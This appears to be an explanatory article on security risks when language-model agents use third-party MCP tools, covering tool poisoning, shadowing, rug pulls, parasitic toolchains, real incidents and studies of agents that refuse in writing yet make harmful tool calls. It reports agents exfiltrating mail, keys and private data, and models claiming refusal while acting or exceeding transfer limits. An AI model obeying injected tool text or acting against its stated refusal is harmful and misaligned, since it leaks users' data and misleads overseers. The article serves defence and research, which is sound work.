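# Malicious tools and language model agents: how deployments are defended and who is responsible

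## What happens when a language model uses someone else's tool?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can draft an email but cannot send one. Developers enable it to act by connecting it to tools, which are functions outside the model that another program runs when the model requests them. A tool might send mail, read a file or fetch a forecast. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. Since November 2024, a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let agents use tools that anyone can publish. The publishers are often people the user has never heard of.

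A malicious tool is one its author built to work against whoever connects it. Like other malicious software, it can run harmful code on the user's machine. It can also do harm through text, because the model reads what the tool's author wrote and may act on it. Understanding this second kind of harm requires knowing what the model reads, in what order, and where each piece came from.

### The agent loop

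Suppose an assistant has two tools. The company that makes the assistant wrote the mail tool, which searches the user's mailbox and sends messages. A stranger wrote the weather tool, which the user found online. The user asks the assistant to email tomorrow's Sacramento forecast to her sister Ana.

The application she types into is the host. It is ordinary software, separate from the model, and it does most of the work:

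1. The host assembles a prompt. This holds the system prompt (the standing instructions in which the host's developer sets out how the assistant should behave), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. Here it names the forecast tool and gives Sacramento's latitude and longitude.
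3. The host runs the call and receives the forecast.
4. The host adds the forecast to the end of the prompt and sends the whole thing back to the model.
5. The model produces a second call, this time to the mail tool, with Ana's address and a message. The host sends the mail and adds the confirmation to the prompt.
6. The model produces a reply to the user and no further call, which ends the loop.

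OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes much the same sequence and states explicitly that the developer's application has to execute each call. The model only writes a request, and the host's code carries it out. The host can therefore check every action before it happens, if its developer built it to do so.

Real tasks run longer than this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex sends the model the full history each time, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the last one, until the history grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. A sentence that a tool returned early on is therefore still in the prompt many decisions later.

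### Who wrote what the model reads

The text that the model has before it at any moment is its context. By the end of the Sacramento request the context has at least five sources:

| Text in the model's context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The host's developer |
| Description of the mail tool | The host's developer |
| Description of the weather tool | The stranger |
| Request to email the forecast | The user |
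| Call to the weather tool | The model |
| Forecast | The stranger's program, perhaps passing on text from elsewhere |
| Call to the mail tool | The model |
| Result from the mail tool | The host developer's program, plus the senders of any messages it returns |
| Final reply | The model |

Text from the third party that wrote the tool reaches the model twice, first as the tool's description, which is placed prominently in the prompt before the user has typed anything. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, followed by any system prompt the developer has supplied. OpenAI also inserts tool definitions into the system message. The third party's text therefore sits in the part of the prompt that developers use to give the model instructions.

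A tool's description contains instructions for the model. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, covering when the model should use it and when it should not. An honest weather server depends on the model following these instructions, so a host cannot have the model disregard everything a tool's author tells it.

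The stranger who wrote the server also controls what the forecast says. Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart*, the official tutorial for beginners, shows how to build this kind of weather server. The program fetches data from the US National Weather Service and assembles the text it returns to the host. A server's author could alter that data or add text unrelated to the weather.

Before the model can process a prompt, software converts all of these pieces into a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which language models operate. Labels in the sequence mark where a piece came from. Bolin lists the roles that OpenAI's interface assigns to messages, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and a model gives more weight to a developer than to a forecast only because it was trained to. Mainstream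 language models have no separate channel for data. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so nothing in the name can run as a command.

### Hosts, servers and registries

Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an assistant with a tool, such as a calendar or a database. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024 so that any host could work with any tool that followed the standard. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation.

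In the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's documented architecture, a server is a program that offers tools, and a host is an application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, that connects to servers. The host manages each connection through a separate component called a client. The host requests a list of tools from each server, which returns their names, descriptions and required input formats. The host merges these lists into one and makes it available to the model. When the model calls a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. A server can later change its list of tools and notify the host, which typically fetches the new version.

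Local servers run on the user's machine, while the host reaches remote servers over the internet. A local server is a program the user installs, and unless something confines it, it can read her files without involving the model. Hosts do not always confine it. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not extend to tools from MCP servers. A remote server cannot read her files directly, but its author can change what it does at any time without altering anything on her machine.

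One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. In the example, the weather server receives a pair of coordinates and a little technical information about the request. It has no connection to the mailbox, but its description and forecasts enter the same context that the model uses when it calls the mail tool.

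People find servers through registries, sites or services that list or distribute them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues observed in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) that anyone could publish a server on GitHub or npm, which are general-purpose code-sharing platforms, and that community developers rather than large companies had written the vast majority of servers. A server's author controls its code and documentation, including the block of settings that users copy into the host to install it. Plugins, browser extensions and skills (packages of instructions and files that an agent loads when it needs them) raise the same problem, because each lets an outsider place code or text inside an application that already has the user's access.

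By most measures, the use of MCP is growing very fast. Anthropic said the software kits for building MCP servers and hosts were downloaded more than 700 million times a month in November 2026, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use MCP, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a more direct sign of use. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users were triggering 98 times as many MCP tool calls by August as in January, though it gives no absolute number for either month.

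AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026, nearly all of them from the official registry. The site could measure installs for fewer than a third of these, and ten servers made up about 65% of the installs it measured. Most listed servers therefore have few users or an unknown number, so popularity is little help in judging them.

The kinds of tools in use have also changed. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools and used downloads to estimate each kind's share of use. Tools that change something, by editing a file or sending a message, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rest only read or analyse. Most of the tools that act support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some carry out financial transactions. The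 percentages are approximate because Stein could see downloads and not the calls themselves, but a shift that large probably reflects a real change. The shift matters because a deceived agent that can only read may give its user a wrong answer, while one with tools that act may also send mail or move money.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Suppose the stranger's server adds a sentence to the forecast telling the assistant to forward Ana's recent messages to an outside address. The server can't open her mailbox itself, so the attack relies on the assistant's access. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, it will next call the mail tool to forward the messages. A host that checks nothing will carry out the call, and Ana may still get her forecast.

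In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an incoming email or a tool's output. In direct prompt injection, the user gives the model instructions that conflict with those of the application's developer. A customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's rules and reveal its system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, has argued for keeping it distinct from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to overcome the model's own training to get help with something harmful that the model would normally refuse. A single message can attempt both direct injection and a jailbreak.

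In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the injected request may look harmless. A mail assistant routinely forwards messages for its user, so the only problem with a request to forward one here is that it comes from an attacker instead of the user. A model that is very good at recognising dangerous requests could still miss this one.

### Safety training, refusals and attack success

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It comes after the initial training, in which the model learns from a vast amount of text, and it usually works by showing the model examples of good responses and rewarding it for producing similar ones. Zhao and colleagues built malicious servers, tried them on a range of hosts and models, and found that the attacks' success depended jointly on the host's design, the model's safety training and the user's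 awareness.

A refusal is an explicit decision by the model not to do what it was asked. Given the doctored forecast, the model refuses if it tells Ana that the weather tool's output contains an instruction to forward her mail and that it will not comply. An attack can also fail without a refusal. The model might send Ana the forecast and ignore the extra sentence, which leaves her mail safe, or it might try to forward the messages and get the address wrong. In the second case the attack fails by luck, and a more capable model may not make the same mistake.

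Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. If the assistant forwards the mail in 12 trials out of 100, the rate is 12%. The refusal rate is lower than 88%, because the other 88 trials also include some in which the model ignored the attack or tried to carry it out and failed. The success rate also depends on what the experimenters count as the goal. Some might count a success as soon as the model issues the harmful call, while others might require that the mail actually be sent, which gives the host a chance to block it.

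A low attack success rate can also mislead, because an agent may meet the same attack many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate, an assistant that reads one hostile forecast a day has about a 63% chance of losing the mail within a hundred days.

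## What can a malicious tool do, and has it happened?

Doctoring a forecast is one of many attacks that a hostile server's author can try. Zhao and colleagues looked for others by dividing an MCP server into its components and working out what an attacker could do with each.

They divide a server into six parts. Every server has metadata (its name, version and documentation), a configuration (the settings with which the host starts it or connects to it) and initialization logic (the code that runs when it starts). It can also offer tools, resources and templates. Resources are data, such as a log file or a digital book. Templates, which MCP calls "prompts", are ready-made requests that the user picks from a menu. The metadata, configuration and initialization logic each account for one category of attack. Tools, resources and templates account for three each, because each has a description,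 some code behind it and an output, which brings the total to twelve.

The attacker in this scheme writes a server, publishes it on a public site under an attractive name and waits for people to install it. The server follows the protocol, and the attacker may build it with the official software kit, so a host can't detect the attack by looking for malformed messages. The host works as its developer intended, nobody has tampered with the model, and the user follows the installation instructions in good faith, so any harm comes from connecting sound software to one malicious server. This scheme leaves out some real cases, such as an honest server that passes on a stranger's text, or an attacker who takes over an honest author's package.

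### The model, the user and the machine

The twelve categories are organised by server component, which suits someone inspecting code. Zhao and colleagues also identify three goals an attacker might have: manipulating the model, deceiving the user and compromising the machine. Sorting the categories by goal makes it easier to see which defences could work, although some categories fit more than one goal.

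| Target | Parts of the server an attacker can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Server name; descriptions of tools and resources; outputs of tools, resources and templates | A flight-booking tool returns a confirmation and an instruction to book a particular hotel as well |
| The user | Server name and documentation; descriptions of resources and templates; forms and suggestions shown on screen | A restaurant-booking tool opens a "free meal" lottery form that asks for a government ID number |
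| The machine | Configuration; initialization logic; code behind tools, resources and templates | A server installs a backdoor when the host starts it |

A model chooses tools by their names and descriptions, and it cannot check either against the code. If a fake server called "official-paypal-server" is available alongside PayPal's real one, the model may well choose the fake. A restaurant-booking tool can include a field for the user's health details, supposedly to avoid allergens, and a model trying to fill in every field may supply them.

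Attackers can also exploit outputs, because hosts commonly pass them to the model unfiltered. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a resource returns a genuine system log followed by a false claim that someone has already dealt with any security problems. If a user then asks whether anything is wrong with the system, the agent may answer that nothing is. No data leaves the machine and the agent takes no dangerous action, so a host that checks only for dangerous actions would miss this attack.

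Other attacks target the user instead of the model. MCP lets a server ask the user for more information partway through a task, in wording chosen by the server's author, and the lottery form would appear this way. A server can also suggest completions as the user types, so someone who starts typing "wiki" might accept a misspelled copy of Wikipedia's address from the top of the list. An attacker can also exploit the user's trust in the model. An investment tool might give sound analysis for weeks and then recommend a particular share, and the user may believe the recommendation partly because a trusted assistant passed it on.

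Attacks on the machine are ordinary malware delivered through a new channel. An unconfined local server runs its startup code as soon as the host launches it, before the model has received any text, and that code can install a backdoor or mine cryptocurrency. Most hosts start every configured server each time they launch, without asking the user again, so the code also runs after a restart. Some servers run in a container, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but the settings that a user copies from the server author's documentation can give the container access to the entire disk.

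A tool's code runs only when the model calls the tool, but the model receives the tool's description, not its code. A tool can work exactly as described and also copy its inputs to the attacker. Such an attack contains no hostile instruction for the model to refuse, so better safety training would not prevent it. Zhao and colleagues built a test server for each category, and the five that relied on configuration or code succeeded in every trial, whatever the host or model.

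A remote server can take only the data the host sends it, but that may be a lot. A mail tool, for example, has to receive the user's mail. MCP also lets servers send requests to the user's model, so a server presented as a poem generator could have the model write advertising at the user's expense.

### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs, a company that builds security software for agents, named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. For example, a calculator tool could have an extra text field for notes. The user sees only a tool that adds two numbers, but the model receives the full description, which includes an instruction to copy a file of passwords into the notes field before adding anything.

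Invariant Labs built a calculator of this kind and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read Cursor's server settings file, which often contains credentials for other services, and the private key that lets the user log in to other computers. It then passed both to the calculator. Cursor asked for approval before the call, but the dialog showed only a short summary, and even the expanded view hid the key, so a user would have thought they were approving only a calculation.

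A poisoned tool can affect the model without being called, because its description is already in the model's context. Requiring the user to approve every call to the tool therefore comes too late, as another security company, Trail of Bits, points out in *Jumping the line*. To demonstrate this, the company wrote a tool description falsely stating that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix exposed the user's files to anyone else with access to the machine. The hosts and models the company tried, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran through other tools.

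A model with no reason to doubt the claim about the operating system would treat the prefix as good practice, and a user who had asked for help with unfamiliar commands would be unlikely to know enough to object.

A poisoned description can also have no effect until a trigger appears. In an example from Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the description contains an instruction to forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". Someone who tried the server for ten minutes might notice nothing odd. An attacker could choose a rarer trigger, such as the name of an internal project, to collect only the conversations they want.

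In shadowing, the author of one server writes a description that changes how the agent uses a tool from another server. Suppose the description of the stranger's weather server said that all outgoing mail must go through a "relay" address, which belongs to the stranger. The mail tool works properly, but the agent gives it the wrong address. Invariant Labs tested this by connecting Cursor to a legitimate mail server and a malicious calculator. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and the change appeared only in the inputs to the mail tool.

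Shadowing defeats the separation that MCP is meant to provide between servers, because the model carries the attacker's instruction from one server to another. It can also mislead anyone who reviews the call log, because the agent may never call the malicious tool, and the log will then show only trusted tools.

In a rug pull, a tool changes after the user has approved it. The weather server might work as expected for a month and then change its description, when the user has stopped paying attention. Its code can also change. Zhao and colleagues note that the installation settings for a local server can make the host fetch the latest version at every launch, so a user who carefully read the source code on Monday may be running different code on Tuesday.

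Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, thinks that at least rug pulls are preventable if hosts show users a tool's original description and alert them when it changes. This would work for changes to descriptions, but not when a server changes its code and keeps the same description.

### How harmless tools leak data together

An attack can succeed even when no tool is malicious and each one works as its author intended. Suppose a user asks her assistant for the latest posts about a conference, and one post contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to look up a settings file and email it to a stranger. The assistant fetches the post with one tool, reads the file with a second and sends it with a third.

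Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, call this a parasitic toolchain attack and divide it into three stages: taking in the hostile text, collecting private data and sending it out. They are a different team from the one behind the twelve categories, and they object to that team's starting point, a malicious server that people have to install. They argue that getting people to install one is difficult in practice, whereas anyone can write a post. Their attacker controls no server, only some text on the internet and an address to receive the data.

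The team collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers in three public listings to see how many could serve in such a chain. A language model read the tools' descriptions and picked out 5,666 that looked capable of at least one stage. The team then had a host call these tools to see what they did. Three reviewers checked the model's judgements at both steps. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. A few could do more than one. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers, 27.2% of those collected.

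These percentages are easy to misread, because a tool that fetches web pages is not faulty and an attacker needs only one tool for each stage. The more important figure is the share of users whose agents have all three abilities at once, which a census of servers can't provide. That share could be large even if the tools were rare, since many people want an assistant that browses, reads files and sends mail. The 8.7% is probably also an undercount, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others failed to run.

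Only two of the 1,360 servers in the census offered tools for all three stages, so most chains run across servers. A defender who inspects servers one at a time will miss these chains, because each server looks harmless by itself.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues also tested whether the chains worked. They built ten from mostly popular tools, set Cursor to run without asking for approval, and tried each chain ten times. Nine of the chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts caused a leak. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent it through Gmail, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked was meant to take the agent from a web page to a list of work plans and then to the name of a music collection. The team concluded that attackers find it harder to link tools that have little to do with each other.

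The team then tried the Gmail chain on seven models in five hosts, using three wordings of the hostile text. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked nothing in 75 trials each, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in more than 70% of theirs. The choice of model therefore affects the risk considerably, unlike with malicious code. But resisting three fixed wordings is weak evidence that a model would resist a real attacker, who can keep trying new ones.

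These rates also can't be read as rates for ordinary users, because some users would have noticed a request to approve an odd email. But others would never be asked. According to Anthropic figures that Zhao, Hou and colleagues cite, about 20% of new users let their agent act without any approval, and the share rises above 40% with experience.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Most of the well-known cases are demonstrations, in which researchers attacked accounts they had set up themselves. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) describes an attack that combined shadowing with a rug pull. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server, which could read and send the user's messages, and to a malicious server whose only tool offered a fact of the day. The tool's description was harmless the first time the malicious server ran, but from the second launch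 on it included instructions to redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history.

WhatsApp's encryption did not stop the attack, because the data left in a properly encrypted message from the user's own account. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the machine would not have stopped it either, because the server's code did nothing harmful. The user had to approve the message in Cursor, but she would have seen an unfamiliar phone number and a message that appeared to read "Hi", with the chat history far off to the right and no visible scrollbar.

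Two days later Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. The text that had worked in a tool description failed in a message until the researchers disguised it as part of the legitimate server's output. They suspected that models give tool outputs less weight than tool descriptions, perhaps because of training.

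Anyone who used the WhatsApp server with an agent could have been exposed, but the researchers reported no victims. Cursor, the host, did not tell the user that a description had changed, and its approval dialog hid the important part of the message. Invariant Labs' post describes no fix for either failure.

Invariant Labs' next demonstration, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), used GitHub's own MCP server. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public one. The researchers filed an issue containing hidden instructions on a public repository they had created for the test, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the fictional owner's private repositories and published what it found on the public repository, including the owner's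 salary and plans to move to South America.

GitHub's server gave the agent access to everything the owner could reach, as the owner had asked, and the agent copied information from private repositories to a public one. The server had no bug in the usual sense. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, and suggested a rule enforced outside it that limits an agent to one repository per session. Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default, but many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

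In August 2025, GitHub began checking tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and other credentials (GitHub, 2025). This check is useful, but it would not have caught a salary. In December, GitHub began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues by default (GitHub, 2025), but this does not remove instructions written in visible text.

The December release also added an optional "lockdown mode", in which the agent sees public issues and comments only if their author has permission to change the repository's code. This would have stopped the demonstration, but it would also stop an agent from reading bug reports by outsiders, which are much of what a public project's issue list is for. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), a security advisory from June, describes a flaw in lockdown mode. When several people shared one server, the server ran everyone's lockdown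 checks with the credentials of whoever had logged in first.

The "agentjacking" report of June 2026 falls somewhere between a demonstration and an attack. Sentry is a service that collects error reports from software so that developers can fix the faults. To send it a report, a program needs only an identifier that Sentry treats as public. Many companies include theirs in the code of their web pages, where anyone can copy it and use it to submit a fake error. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, and the agent retrieves the fake one through Sentry's MCP server and runs a command that the attacker put in it, with all the developer's permissions.

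The fake errors imitated the layout of Sentry's own advice on fixing problems. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet put the attack's success rate at 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but doesn't give the number of attempts. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. These products were current in mid-2026, so the clean record of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the earlier chain tests offers little reassurance. A request to run a repair command is also easier to mistake for part of the job than a request to email a settings file to a stranger.

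Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations whose identifiers would accept a fake error, though some of them may never have connected an agent to Sentry. A better measure of the danger is that the company's test code ran outside its own laboratory. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on planted errors, some of them in organisations as large as the Fortune 500. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* gives the figure as more than 100 companies, rather than agents.

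Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a filter for hostile content. According to SC Media, a broader fix remains difficult because agents treat untrusted output as commands. Sentry also can't stop accepting reports from strangers, because it exists to collect errors from software running on other people's devices.

### Attacks on real users

The first malicious MCP server known to have been used against real people was postmark-mcp, which the security company Koi exposed in September 2025. Postmark, a service that businesses use to send emails such as invoices and password resets, had published a genuine MCP server on GitHub. A developer with no connection to the company copied the code and put it on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

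The attack did not require deceiving a model. The agent called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it and reported success, and the extra copy never appeared in the agent's context. Under the twelve categories, this was an attack through a tool's code, helped by a misleading name and a rug pull.

The package's fifteen clean versions were apparently released within two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi's account gives the impression of a longer record, portraying the package as one that developers had come to rely on over those fifteen versions, and Postmark's statement also describes trust built up over fifteen versions.

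The number of victims is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that about 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. It estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day in total, and it calls this a guess. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's lifetime. Some of those came before the malicious version, and others may have been automated copies that nobody ran. None of the three accounts names an organisation that lost mail.

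When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That prevented new installations, but existing copies continued to forward mail. Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email. It also said it had never published its server on npm, which a careful user could have discovered beforehand. A public database of malicious packages listed the case on 26 September (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025).

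OSV also lists as malicious three versions of an MCP server package from Postman, an unrelated company that makes tools for software developers. The record links them to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025 by infecting legitimate packages. Checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because Postman was the genuine publisher and was itself a victim. People who installed the package while an infected version was available could have received malware.

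Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that researchers had found ten indirect prompt injections in the wild that targeted AI agents. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

This evidence is too fragmentary to establish how often attacks succeed. That would require knowing how many agents encountered hostile text or installed a hostile server, and how many of those agents did what the attacker wanted. The available figures are counts of downloads, exposed identifiers or injections found, and several come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe.

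The known cases are probably also a skewed sample, because malicious code is much easier to detect than injected text. Koi caught postmark-mcp with software that flags suspicious changes between versions of a package. When injected text hijacks a coding agent, the result looks like a developer running an authorised command, and a shadowed mail tool looks like a user sending mail. It is therefore hard to tell whether the two malicious packages stand out because attackers prefer code or because defenders already know how to look for it.

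## Does a model that refuses in conversation also refuse to act?

In the attacks described so far, the harmful code or instruction comes from someone other than the user. A user who asks outright for something harmful is a simpler test of safety training, because the training prepares models for that situation. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated tool for reading patient records and asked for a patient's full file "quietly", without an access request. Google's Gemma 3 27B replied that it could not do this and cited privacy law, but in the same turn it called the records tool with the option for protected health information switched on.

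A user who saw only the reply would think the model had refused. The host, meanwhile, would have a call to carry out.

### Why refusals might not reach the tools

Safety training mostly rewards what a model writes, as judged by human raters or another model, but an agent does much of its harm through tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) suggest that writing a reply and choosing a tool are partly separate processes inside the model, and that training has mainly shaped the first. If their dual pathway hypothesis is right, a model can learn to refuse a request in writing without learning to avoid the harmful tool call.

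A language model produces tool calls token by token, just as it produces prose, so training that changes its prose might well change its tool calls too, though how much has to be tested by experiment. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a discouraging early result from Kumar and colleagues in 2024, in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

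### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model played an assistant in a workplace setting such as a law firm, a school or a drug trial, with four or five simulated tools. Most of the harmful requests used a known jailbreak, such as a false claim of seniority or an invented emergency, while others simply asked for restricted data. The system prompt was neutral, added safety instructions, or urged the model to use its tools freely. This produced 17,420 usable runs, including controls with legitimate requests.

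Software then checked whether each run included a forbidden tool call and whether the final reply refused without revealing personal data. All six models had runs that met both conditions. GPT-5.2 did worst. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in writing in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2% under the same prompt and 1.0% under the prompt with safety instructions.

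These figures are harder to interpret because the final reply comes after the tool calls. A model could query the records, see what they contain and only then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a failure because in a real system the query would already have run. That is a fair standard for a hospital, but it means the 79.3% includes both cases where models acted against their own refusal and cases where they refused late. Late refusal is a hard way to explain some of the behaviour, such as the runs in which GPT-5.2 blanked out social security numbers in its written answer but included them in full in the inputs to its tool calls.

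Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, avoid the ambiguity by looking only at the turn in which the model calls the tool, before any result comes back. They gave seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) one tool that fetches a web page, and 296 requests to use a given page for something harmful. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their calls. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral 7B, which made very few calls, to 46.6% in Mistral Nemo.

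### Why the measure has to be conditional

A model's overall rates of refusal and harmful tool calls can't show whether its refusals in chat carry over to tool use. Suppose two models each receive the same 100 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools. Both refuse 60 in chat, and both make harmful tool calls on 40. Model A makes those calls only on the 40 requests it had agreed to help with in chat. Model B makes 30 of its 40 calls on requests it had refused, so half of its refusals did not carry over.

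The measure that separates them counts only the requests a model refused in chat:

gap = (requests refused in chat that led to a harmful call with tools) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

This gives 0 ÷ 60 = 0% for A and 30 ÷ 60 = 50% for B. Dividing by all 100 requests would also distinguish A from B, but it would make the score misleadingly low for a model that rarely refuses. A third model that refused 10 requests and acted on 8 of them would score 8%, below B's 30%, even though 80% of its refusals failed. The same happens in real data. GPT-5.2 refused in writing in about a third of its harmful-request runs under the tool-encouraging prompt, so its 211 contradictory runs were only 28% of the total.

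### The same request with and without tools

*Mind the GAP* compares a model's words with its actions, but every run had tools, so it does not show how the model behaves in plain chat. (Gupta and colleagues say it asked each question once in plain chat and once with tools, but that is the design of their own study.) *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares behaviour with and without tools, using identical prompts. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B handled bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting payments to get round it. Without tools, Llama never advised breaking the rules. With a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment. Mistral's rates were 0% and 76%. In one case, a model said in chat that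 it could not send $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

The experiment benefits from using identical wording, but its requests were ordinary transfers that exceeded a limit. It therefore tests whether a model follows a company's rule that gets in the way of the task, while safety training is aimed more at requests for fraud or violence. The difference between text and tool use is also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says both models complied perfectly in text, but the results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the rules for up to 18% of prompts in some groups. In the group with emergency appeals, its violation rate was 18% both with and without tools.

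Gupta and colleagues applied the conditional measure described above to overtly harmful requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Half the sets were harmless, leaving 384 harmful sets for each of five open-weight models. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or left an approval field empty.

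| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call on a request refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to its actions more than twice as often. Comparing their chat scores would not reveal this difference. Adding pressure widened the gap between refusing in chat and refusing to act for Qwen and Mistral but not for the other three models, so most of the problem existed without pressure.

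Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Some of its apparent safety therefore comes from a general tendency not to use tools, or difficulty using them, which a better version of the model might not have.

The tool versions of these prompts also named the tool to use, while the chat versions did not mention tools, so the change in wording may account for part of the gap. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful tasks for agents, moving from chat to tool use in steps. Telling the model that it was an agent had no consistent effect. Making the tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, even though the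 prompt still told them to answer in ordinary prose. In the main version of the test, this step accounted for between 35% and 88% of the total fall in refusal, and an explicit instruction to call the tool accounted for the rest.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in refusal rate, from 94% in chat to 10% in the tool runs, and Gemma 4 12B had the smallest, from 94% to 78%. A judge model scored the chat answers, while a program checked the tool runs for the harmful call. This difference in scoring could explain some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 84 points.

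### Where the refusal is lost

One possibility is that a model with tools no longer detects that the request is harmful. Researchers can test this by examining the model's internal state, which at any point is a long list of numbers. They average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction, and a new request's position along it is a rough score for how strongly the model's internal state marks the request as harmful.

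Rodríguez and colleagues found that a score built from chat requests still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, reaching between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But tools in effect raised the threshold for refusing. Requests that registered as mildly harmful were usually refused in chat but led to a tool call when tools were present, and only those that registered as more harmful were refused in both settings.

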